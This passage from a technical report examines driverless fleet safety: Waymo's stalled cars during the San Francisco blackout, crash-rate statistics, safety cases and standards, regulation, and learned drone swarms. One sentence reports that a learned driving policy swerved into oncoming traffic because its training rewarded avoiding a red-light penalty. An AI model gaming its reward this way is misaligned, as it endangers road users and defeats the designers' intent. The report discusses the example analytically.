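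Smith classifies a car by what it does while it waits for an answer. If it continues to move safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition, it is at level 4. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. A robotaxi without a driver would then be relying on a person who may have other requests to answer first.

Waymo, by contrast, emphasizes in its letter to Senator Markey that assistants only give advice, which the car may reject, and that the car remains in charge of driving throughout. A car that loses its connection can continue safely to a suitable place and pull over. But by Waymo's account, the problem in December was late answers, not lost connections. According to the company's filing, cars at dark signals wait until an assistant deals with their request, so a connected car could wait a very long time without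 triggering the fallback.

A time limit would close much of this gap. If no answer arrived within one minute, for example, the car would treat the connection as lost and look for a place to pull over.

A car may not always be able to follow such a rule safely. If it requests help because it cannot determine whether a junction is clear, it should not cross that junction just to find a parking space, and a crowded street may have no space at all. The rule could instead require the car to stop in the best place it can safely reach. Waiting behind the stop line is better than waiting in the middle of the junction, where Fortune reports that some of the Waymo cars stopped. Even a strict minimum standard for individual cars would not be enough for a fleet, because 100 properly parked cars can still obstruct an evacuation route.

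### Koopman's diagnosis and Waymo's changes

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

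The timeline partly supports him, since almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, said at the March hearing that the company did not immediately cancel trips because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

But suspending the service does not take the cars off the road. SFMTA received most of its incident reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension, when the cars still had to drive back past the same dark signals. Waymo had begun recalling cars at about 3 pm because its depots had lost power too. In the invented fleet, if each of the 800 cars has to send three more requests before it can park, the 40 assistants receive 2,400 requests, which take them an hour to handle. An operator therefore has to start withdrawing cars while its assistants still have time to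 spare.

Waymo accepted much of the criticism. Cooper admitted at the hearing that "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The company has introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, extra training for hotline staff and a way to prioritize problems. The main change is that Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there don't have to ask for confirmation, product director Chinmay Jain told Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

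In the queue example, this lengthens the driving time between requests, which is the most effective remedy if the cars rarely need the answer. It also removes a human check when junctions are most chaotic. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage, but the total doesn't separate crossings that a person confirmed from the rest. Waymo would need to show that unconfirmed crossings were as safe as confirmed ones.

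The new message also covers only one cause. It would not help with a jam after a fireworks show, a flood or an earthquake, when hundreds of cars could request help for other reasons. Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge and told the commission that it raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules under discussion. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, disagreed, telling Axios that "California loses power all the time". SFMTA likewise argues that cities know such disasters will happen, whatever companies call them. Cummings and SFMTA have the better argument, because an operator doesn't need to predict the particular disaster to know that many of its cars may one day need help at the same time.

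### Requirements for a fleet

The events suggest several requirements that would not appear in a specification for one car:

- A car that waits too long for help should move out of the way on its own if it safely can. The operator should set the time limit in advance and apply it to slow answers as well as lost connections.
- Losing the company's servers should not leave cars standing in traffic. Engineers can test this by disconnecting many cars at once, on a closed track or in simulation.
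- The operator should limit the number of cars to what its assistants can handle in a bad hour. In the queue example the limit is c × (D + s) / s, or 280 cars. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary.
- The software that assigns requests should take account of where the cars are. It should free the car at the front of a blocked line first, and give priority to cars on emergency routes.
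- Emergency workers should be able to move a car without waiting for the operator's staff or relying on the phone network. The operator should also staff the hotline separately, so that a surge in requests from cars does not delay calls from dispatchers.
- Cars should keep enough charge to leave a long jam, and depots should have backup power or an alternative site.

Crashes per mile can't show whether a fleet meets these requirements. It would be more useful to report the largest number of cars stopped at once, how long they were stopped, and which streets they blocked. SFMTA has asked the state to give cities the number, duration and location of stops, and to require emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows. It also wants companies to practise those plans with the city. Koopman has proposed mock disaster drills at Waymo's test sites.

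Such drills would need to reproduce the ratio of cars to assistants. In the queue example, each car in a drill with 200 cars and all 40 assistants would get its answer in a minute. With 800 cars and the same assistants and driving software, each car would stand still for 14 minutes out of every 20.

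## Crash records, safety cases and rules for driverless fleets

Crashes per mile are the main public evidence that driverless cars are safe. The strength of this evidence depends on how far the fleet has driven and how rare the harm is. Crash records also leave out failures that don't involve a collision, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose that crashes of some kind happen independently, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

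e^(−rn)

This falls to 5% when rn = −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3. So if a fleet has driven n miles without such a crash, the 95% upper bound on its rate is

r = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also explains why 300 meetings without a collision could not rule out a rate of 1 in 100 for the corridor robots.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, applied this reasoning to deaths. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance a fleet must cover without a death is

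n = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover the required distance. That distance depends on the human rate, which changes from year to year. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022, which would cut the distance to 224 million miles.

A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. A fleet ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time. After one death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet's death rate is 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of success, takes more than 10 billion miles.

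### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million in the calculation. It publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because it considers the distance too short for a statistically significant result.

By a rough calculation, two fatal crashes, whoever caused them, would be enough to leave open whether Waymo's fatal-crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash, and it leaves out freeways. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would have been in about six fatal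 crashes. If Waymo had been in none, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the human rate. With one fatal crash the bound would be 1.7, and with two it would be 2.3, slightly above the human rate.

Less severe crashes are common enough for firmer conclusions. In this table, the last column follows from Waymo's percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes, and number expected at the human rate |
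|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3, against 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80, against 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183, against 1,024 |

The gains are largest at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against 404 expected. They had two single-vehicle injury crashes, against 72 expected, and seven with pedestrians, against 93 expected. The gain is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

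In most of the crashes, other drivers ran into the Waymo cars. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but the confidence interval for that reduction includes zero.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found the same pattern across all US operators, using a method that doesn't require mileage data. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, compared with a one-to-one ratio for human drivers. Braking unnecessarily would also lower a car's ratio, since more drivers would run into it. Jang looked for signs of this and found that driverless cars were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars.

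### The human baseline

Every percentage in the table depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo builds its human benchmark from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raises the benchmark for those crashes accordingly.

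Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment. They read the operators' crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The resulting crash rate is 68% lower than the human rate (ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes, it is 81% lower.

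The close agreement on injuries, 81% and 82%, is partly luck, because the underlying rates differ. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark is 1.49. IIHS also reports a lower rate for Waymo's own cars, 0.28 against 0.67, partly because Teoh and colleagues discounted minor complaints of pain. The human benchmarks differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's is 6.71 and the IIHS figure is 1.27. IIHS averages over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. For all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, IIHS found Waymo's rate only 35% lower than the human rate.

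The hour matters as well, because people crash more late at night and Waymo does a larger share of its driving then. Waymo's researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, estimate that human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average. Against that benchmark, over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had:

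- 82% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%);
- 86% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment (80% to 93%);
- 90% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury (78% to 100%).

Empty cars are another complication because they have nobody inside to injure. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Jang examined 167 driverless crashes from several operators and found that 44% of those with an occupied car injured someone, compared with 14% of those with an empty one. The figure for human-driven cars was 66%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity.

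These corrections shrink Waymo's headline result, an 82% reduction in injury crashes. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction is 74%. If every Waymo car had been occupied and injuries had risen in the proportion Jang found, it would be 72%. Both changes together leave a reduction of about 59%, which is still large. Waymo also has a good answer to the objection about empty cars, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and deployments in its own vehicles are 95% below the benchmark.

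*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent-model cars. The two figures are close, so newer cars do not explain the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

### Who did the counting

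Waymo's own researchers wrote the longest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It covers 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and finds 96% (87% to 99%) fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than the human benchmark. Waymo publishes its mileage and the identifiers of its crash reports, so outsiders can repeat the analysis.

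The IIHS study is independent of the company and has been submitted to a journal, but it still relies on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions written by the operators. Jang's work gives a reason for caution about those descriptions. Jang used a language model to determine from them which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car struck the other vehicle, but the model's output matched in only seven. Jang attributes this to the operators' framing. Teoh and colleagues also used such descriptions to judge who struck whom, though the framing may be less likely to mislead human readers.

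Waymo's crash record does not show how safe other companies' driverless cars are. In 2022 and 2023, Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate other companies' crash rates.

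Teoh and colleagues add that a fleet can crash less than people do and still not be "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard. The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on surface streets in the cities studied. It is much weaker on deaths, and it does not settle how the cars compare with careful drivers.

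### What crashes per mile leave out

Waymo's totals combine every software release since its driverless service began. The fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. If a faulty release made its cars as dangerous as human drivers for one week, they would have about 15 injury crashes that week instead of the usual two or three. But the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72 injury crashes per million miles, and the reported reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%.

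Testing each release separately would expose such a fault, but only for common kinds of crash. Human drivers have 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. To show that one release has a lower rate, the whole fleet would need to drive 136 million miles on it without a fatal crash. At the fleet's recent pace, that would take eight months, during which the software could not be updated.

The same problem arises in a new city. Waymo's cars have driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash, which the company lists as a 100% reduction. Average human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so they would have about a 15% chance of having none. Waymo acknowledges that none of the cities in its data gets much snow. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that the company's cars kept meeting situations they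 were not prepared for as the service spread to 15 US cities.

Exposure to failures that affect a whole fleet should be measured in years of operation rather than miles, because a larger fleet drives further but goes through the same number of power cuts. If a company has operated in a city for three years without a citywide stoppage, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of stoppages at one a year, whatever the fleet's size. Shared failures also violate the confidence intervals' assumption that crashes are independent.

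### Safety cases and UL 4600

A company cannot wait for 136 million miles of driving before it releases an update, so it needs a safety case, which is an argument it can check beforehand. A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "these cars pose no unreasonable risk in Phoenix", into narrower claims until each can be supported by a test, a calculation or a record. Waymo says it uses crash statistics to check its process after deployment, and bases the decision to release software on its safety case and internal approval rules.

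UL 4600, first published in 2020, is the main standard for safety cases for driverless vehicles. Koopman, who criticized Waymo's response to the blackout, led the drafting. The standard requires a company to argue that its vehicle is acceptably safe, to address a long list of hazards or explain why they do not apply, and to have an independent assessor examine the result. The list covers maintenance, software updates and the people who support the vehicle, as well as driving. The standard does not prescribe a design, a test distance or a pass mark.

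The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that would show that a claim in the argument is false. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a remote assistant answers 99.9% of requests within one minute. The indicator would be the share of late answers, and a surge like the one in San Francisco would push it past its limit within minutes. The operator would then have to treat the argument as invalid, even if no car had crashed.

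A safety case can still be wrong. The company that wants to deploy the car writes it, and even a well-organised document can omit a hazard nobody thought of. UL 4600 also lets the company choose what counts as acceptable risk, so two compliant fleets may not be equally safe.

### Faults, and hazards without faults

Two older traditions of car safety supply much of the evidence. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation occurs, and how well a driver could control it, and these ratings together set an integrity level from A to D. Level D, the strictest, applies when all three ratings are at their worst, and each step down in any rating lowers the level by one. A steering motor that loses power at speed is a typical case. A driverless car has no driver to take control,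 so designers can't count a driver's reactions as a safeguard.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, a subject called the safety of the intended functionality. For example, a camera may work correctly while the network that processes its images mistakes a white lorry for the sky. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers should then use analysis and testing to reduce the risk from known hazards to an acceptable level and to find as many unknown hazards as possible.

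Most failures of learned policies fall under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a component fault. For example, the Tartu policy swung into the oncoming lane because its training had rewarded avoiding a red-light penalty. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with machine learning in road vehicles, including the choice of training data.

Neither standard covers the robotaxi outages well. In San Francisco the cars behaved as designed, and the hazard came from the number of cars waiting at once. An engineer could treat this as an insufficiency under ISO 21448, but would have to analyse the fleet and its assistants together, and both standards were developed around the single vehicle. UL 4600 is a better starting point because its scope is wider.

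### A short argument for a learned policy

Suppose a company wants to run several hundred cars with a learned policy in one city. A much simplified safety case might make these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Where it is thin |
|---|---|---|
| The policy drives safely in normal traffic | Simulation, track tests, crash record | Simulated people may be too predictable, and the record comes from older software |
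| A separate checker stops unsafe paths | Records of rejected paths, tests with deliberately bad ones | The policy and the checker may overlook the same object |
| After a fault, the car stops in a suitable place | ISO 26262 analysis, tests with disabled parts | A place that suits one car may not suit fifty |
| Copies of the policy can share the road | Simulation with many copies and varied human drivers | Little public evidence from real fleets |
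| The company can cope when many cars need help | Drills, staffing calculations | San Francisco's assistants fell behind |
| The other claims still hold after an update | Repeated tests, gradual release | A release gets too few miles to reveal rare harms |

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* outlines how the company supports the claims about driving and checking. It describes simulations in which other traffic reacts to Waymo's car, and an automated critic that looks for poor driving on the road and in simulation. Reactive traffic is an advantage over replayed recordings. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude that measuring how closely a policy's path matches a recorded one gives limited evidence of safe driving. Waymo uses reinforcement learning but does not state whether the simulated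 traffic includes copies of its own driver that are also learning, so it's unclear whether its training counts as multi-agent.

Waymo also has an on-board validation layer that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws. The company calls this layer independent, but it is partly learned. It is therefore harder to inspect than the rules on the Tennessee signs and needs its own safety argument.

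How much such a checker helps depends on whether its mistakes coincide with the policy's. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 miles and the checker misses one dangerous path in 10,000. If the mistakes are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in 100 million miles. But if one in 100 of the policy's dangerous paths is dangerous because of an object that neither component detects, a dangerous path gets through about once every million miles, and improving the checker's rules would hardly help. Evidence for this claim should therefore include tests in which the sensors are wrong. Guan and colleagues list run-time safety assurance among the field's unsolved problems.

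Evidence about deaths has to come mostly from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own driving system in their place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the system avoids human mistakes, but it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make, because the sample contains only crashes that people had.

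The claim about copies also deserves more attention. Teoh and colleagues briefly mention two minor crashes in which one Cruise car sideswiped another, one in April 2023 and one in May. A company could test the claim by simulating several hundred copies on its own street map, with blocked lanes and delayed sensor data, and counting standoffs as well as collisions.

### The UN draft and US federal rules

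In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. Earlier UN rules covered narrower functions, such as keeping to a lane on a motorway. The draft would require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, present a safety case for the vehicle, and monitor and report on its performance in service. It would apply to both learned and hand-written software. A safety case could cover how copies of a controller interact, but approval is for a type of vehicle and does not determine how many of those vehicles can operate safely in a city.

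Gioino reports that the United States had no federal safety law for automated vehicles in early May 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bipartisan bill, would create one, but it was still a draft, and versions from 2017 and 2021 had failed to pass. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but include no test of how a driving policy performs.

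The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, acts mainly after something goes wrong. It can demand a recall, which covers the whole fleet when every car runs the defective software. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. An amendment in June 2025 raised the reporting threshold for minor property damage, bringing it closer to the threshold for human drivers. But companies don't have to report mileage, or incidents without a crash, such as a stopped robotaxi delaying an ambulance. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location, separately for driverless and supervised cars. That would make it easier to monitor safety in new cities and after new software releases, although the reports would still omit outages.

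### California and China after the outages

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission issues permits to carry passengers in them. The state can withdraw these permits. In October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the department withdrew Cruise's permits, which stopped the company's entire driverless fleet in the state.

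Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, added rules that apply from 1 July 2026. Police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Companies must staff a telephone line for emergency officials and give people at the scene a way to talk to a remote operator. When officials send a message to keep out of an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

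This last duty applies to the fleet as a whole, regardless of how the cars learned to drive. Waymo received such a message on the evening of the blackout, but a car waiting for an assistant may stay where it is. A stricter rule would set a deadline for the cars to leave and require the company to demonstrate that many cars can meet it at once.

City officials have pressed for changes because much of the burden of dealing with stranded robotaxis falls on their staff, although cities neither own nor license the cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told the March hearing that emergency workers were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis.

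China reacted more forcefully to the Wuhan outage. A few weeks later, the government suspended new permits for automated driving nationwide, Gioino reports, citing Bloomberg. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, begin new tests or expand to more cities. The freeze applied to Baidu and also to companies whose cars had not stopped. It did not cover business abroad, and by August The Star was reporting a plan by Uber and the Chinese company Pony AI to deploy 2,000 robotaxis in Europe.

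Of these measures, the Chinese pause limits the number of cars most directly, and that number was the main variable in the San Francisco backlog. But the pause is crude, because a fleet held at its present size can still lose contact with its servers, and the pause does not by itself require anyone to test what happens then. A permit could instead make growth conditional, so that a company with 200 cars could run 400 only after its 200 had cleared the road in a mass disconnection test.

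## Drone swarms outside the simulator

Learned drone swarms have no safety record comparable to Waymo's. The public evidence comes from short research flights, mostly with five to eight small quadrotors (drones with four rotors). A drone also has a harder time stopping than a car does, because it can hover only until its battery runs down and then has to land on whatever is below.

Since 2021, several groups have trained swarm policies in simulation and flown them on real drones, at first indoors with tracking cameras and more recently outdoors. Another group tested whether a swarm can check itself for collisions by radio. It used conventionally programmed drones rather than a learned policy, but its measurements give a good idea of how well the check would work with one.

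### Policies that control the rotors

In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a policy by MARL in simulation and flew it on up to eight Crazyflies, quadrotors about 10 centimetres across. The policy is end-to-end, meaning one neural network turns observations directly into a thrust for each rotor. The simulator added noise to the observations and made the effects of a collision partly random, so that the policy would not rely on exact physics.

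That work used a space without obstacles. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Collision Avoidance and Navigation for a Quadrotor Swarm*, added columns as tall as the room. Each drone's network receives 40 numbers:

- the drone's position relative to its goal, its velocity, orientation, rate of rotation and height;
- the relative positions and velocities of its two nearest neighbours;
- nine distances to the nearest obstacle, measured from a grid of points 10 centimetres apart.

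In simulations with 32 drones, results were most stable when each drone received the positions of two neighbours. Performance fell when each received all 31 others' positions, probably because the larger input made learning harder.

The reward at each step subtracts a penalty for distance from the goal and a fixed penalty for each new collision. Another penalty discourages drones from flying close together:

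penalty = α × max(1 − d / d_close, 0)

where d is the distance to a neighbour and d_close is the distance at which the penalty begins. At half that distance, the penalty is half of α. Smaller terms discourage hitting the floor, spinning, tilting and using a lot of thrust. Each episode starts with new obstacles and with random starting heights, orientations and velocities.

Collisions are hard to learn from because each lasts only one or two steps in an episode of 1,500. Huang and colleagues therefore save the state of the simulation from 1.5 seconds before each collision. Some later episodes start from these saved states, so the drones repeatedly practice avoiding the same crash. This reduced the share of drones that collided at least once per episode from 12% to 5%. After a set number of replays, the program deletes the state, because Huang and colleagues assume it is too difficult for the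 current policy. This makes training more efficient but discards the situations that a safety case would most need to examine.

In a separate simulated comparison with eight drones, 3% of the drones using the learned policy collided, compared with 1% of those using a hand-designed controller with a barrier function. The learned policy took shorter routes and needed 5 milliseconds per decision, while the hand-designed controller needed 21. The learned policy also worked in gaps of 15 centimetres, where the hand-designed controller failed.

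A collision rate of 3% per drone means a higher crash rate per episode. With eight drones, an average of 0.24 drones per episode are in a collision. About one episode in eight has a crash if every collision involves two drones, and closer to one in four if every collision is between one drone and a column.

### What motion capture supplied

Huang and colleagues shrank the network to 1,820 parameters to fit the policy on a Crazyflie, which has a 168 MHz processor and 192 kilobytes of memory. In simulation, 88% of drones with this small network reached their goals without a collision, and 4% collided. Eight real drones then flew among five obstacles without further training.

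A Vicon motion-capture system, whose fixed cameras track markers on each drone, supplied these drones' positions 100 times a second. The team also gave the drones a list of the obstacles' locations, so they did not have to work out any positions themselves. Outdoors, a small drone might have only GPS, with position updates eight times a second and an error of 1.5 metres, which is 15 times the width of a Crazyflie.

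The flights show that the network runs on a tiny processor and can fly real drones. Huang and colleagues do not report how many flights there were or how many ended in a collision, so readers cannot calculate a real-world collision rate. They acknowledge that their method guarantees neither safety nor stability.

### Learned swarms with their own sensors

Two years later, members of the same laboratory flew six Crazyflies without the cameras, indoors and outdoors, at up to 2 metres per second (*LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The drones did all sensing and computing on board. Each drone measured distances to obstacles up to 2 metres away with a 32-zone sensor and received the positions and velocities of its two closest neighbours by radio.

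During training, a barrier function determines when a drone is in danger. The reward then stops penalising jerky or wasteful flight, so the policy learns to escape however it can. No safety filter runs in flight, so nothing corrects a bad thrust command. Such a filter would have to run very often and would need the obstacles' positions and shapes, which the drones don't have.

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, also flew drones without radio or external positioning. Each of their five quadrotors carries a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, and detects the others by the reflective tape on their bodies. The leader has a map of waypoints and a conventional planner. The other four use a learned policy, without information about the destination or which drone is leading. They stay with the group, and the leader's movement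 draws the group along.

To reproduce weaknesses of the real sensors, the simulator added errors of about 2 centimetres to neighbours' positions and delayed this information by 0.2 seconds. It also hid drones that were behind others or outside the scanner's vertical field of view, which runs from 7 degrees below the horizontal to 52 degrees above. The reward penalised followers for coming within 1.6 metres of another drone, straying more than 2 metres from the group's centre or approaching obstacles, and it favoured flying at the leader's height. Without the terms for height and level flight, success fell to between 3% and 11%, because the drones drifted out of one another's view.

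Choi and colleagues trained the policy with four followers, then varied that number in simulation, running 100 trials for each setting. A trial succeeded if every drone reached the destination without a collision.

| Followers | Success without obstacles | Success with gaps of at least 5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 93% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% |
| 6 | 100% | 88% |
| 8 | 98% | 56% |
| 10 | 93% | 46% |

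The drones have to stay at similar heights to detect one another, so larger groups spread sideways. A group with ten followers was about 4.6 metres wide, which left almost no room in a 5-metre gap.

The real swarm flew once in each of five places, two indoors and three outdoors, including a patch of low forest. No drone collided, but a swarm that had collisions on 45% of such flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing all five without one. The real swarm also spread out more, with an average radius of 2.3 to 2.9 metres, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 metres for the same number of drones in simulation. At a radius of 2.5 metres, five drones span the full width of a 5-metre gap, so the simulated success rates may be too high for the real swarm.

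Other recent policies handle more varied tasks. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained drones to surround a moving target and flew them outdoors with onboard LiDAR (*Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit*, 2026). Zhou, Zhu and colleagues used MARL to train separate policies for different tasks, then combined them with a small network that weights each policy's output (*Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control*, 2026). In simulations with 10 to 100 drones and up to 50 obstacles, 96% to 100% of runs succeeded. The combined controller also flew larger quadrotors in woodland without GPS.

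In indoor flights by Zhou and colleagues, eight Crazyflies raced through gates at up to 2 metres per second without a collision, but the distance between drones fell almost to 5 centimetres, the team's threshold for a collision. A success rate can give little information about safety margins because it would count this flight the same as one with a metre to spare.

### Checking for collisions by radio

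Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, tested an independent check outdoors. Outdoor tests of this kind are rare: in the team's survey of 330 papers, only 8% included any outdoor experiment. The swarm had up to eight quadrotors, each with GPS, a Raspberry Pi computer and a low-power radio. The drones followed programmed missions, so no learning was involved. The check has five steps:

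1. Every half second, each drone takes its GPS position and velocity and widens them into ranges to allow for error. The allowance for position is 1.5 metres in each direction.
2. It calculates a reach set, which contains every state that the drone could reach in the next four seconds under a simple model of its motion. The program stores this set as a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each coordinate.
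3. It broadcasts the box together with the time at which the four seconds began.
4. A drone that receives a box first checks whether the four seconds have already passed. If they have, the box is useless.
5. Otherwise, the drone compares the box with its own. If the two boxes intersect, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

Two boxes intersect only if their ranges overlap on every axis. Suppose one drone's box covers 0 to 20 metres east and another's covers 18 to 40 metres east, and the boxes also overlap from north to south. If the first box covers heights of 10 to 13 metres and the second 15 to 18 metres, they do not intersect and neither drone brakes.

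Face-lifting calculates the box by pushing each face outwards by the greatest speed possible during a time step, multiplied by the length of the step. Long steps make the box too large. Suppose a drone brakes from 10 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared, so that it stops after 10 metres. One step of two seconds uses the top speed throughout and gives 20 metres. Two steps of one second give 10 + 5 = 15 metres, and four steps of half a second give 12.5 metres.

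The program starts with one step of four seconds, then repeatedly halves the step and recalculates until its 5-millisecond limit. Stopping early is safe but can cause false alarms. In one of the paper's examples, two boxes overlap after 1 millisecond of calculation but are clearly separate after 50.

The motion model in the published equation is

x(t + h) = x(t) + v × h

where x is position, v is velocity and h is the length of the step. This assumes that the drone keeps its present velocity. The text also refers to measured accelerations, but the equation has no term for them.

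Each drone broadcasts a single box for all four seconds, so two drones that would pass through the same point three seconds apart still set off an alarm. The box's area also depends on the direction of flight. A drone flying at 10 metres per second along one axis of the map has a box of about 43 metres by 3 metres, or 129 square metres. If it flies diagonally at the same speed, the box is about 31 metres on each side and covers almost 1,000 square metres.

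### The flights and the 140 forced conflicts

The team made 140 individual drone flights, including six swarm flights with eight drones each. A check took about 500 to 520 milliseconds, of which the radio took 300 to 500. Calculating the box took about 5 milliseconds in the later flights, and comparing two boxes took less than one millisecond. The slowest broadcast took 0.97 seconds in the first round of flights and 2.8 seconds in the second, even though the team had improved the software between rounds.

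Only about 60% of the expected messages arrived. Phillips and colleagues point out that if a drone sends five messages, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

This assumes that losses are independent. If a drone's antenna is damaged or a building blocks the signal, all five messages can be lost for the same reason.

In a test of the check, the ground station interrupted a slow tracking mission and ordered all the drones to fly to the same point at the same height. The drones detected all 140 forced conflicts, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have collided, and braked in time. The check has a four-second horizon, so about 0.8 seconds of possible warning was lost, roughly what a half-second cycle and a radio delay would take.

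If the 140 conflicts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed conflicts would be about 2%. They probably were not independent, because drones that flew together received the same order at the same moment. The test was also easier in one respect than a chance meeting of two drones, because when eight drones converge, each can receive a warning from any of the seven others. If all seven boxes overlap its own, the chance that at least one warning arrives in the first round is 99.8%, compared with 60% with only one other drone. Drones heading for a fixed point also fly almost straight, which suits a model that assumes constant velocity.

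### How delay, GPS error and a larger swarm use up the margin

Suppose two drones fly straight at each other, each at 5 metres per second. The gap between them shrinks by 10 metres per second, or 5 metres during one half-second check. Each drone's box reaches 20 metres ahead of it, plus 1.5 metres for GPS error, so the boxes first meet when the drones' GPS positions are 43 metres apart. Suppose also that each drone brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 2.5 metres to stop.

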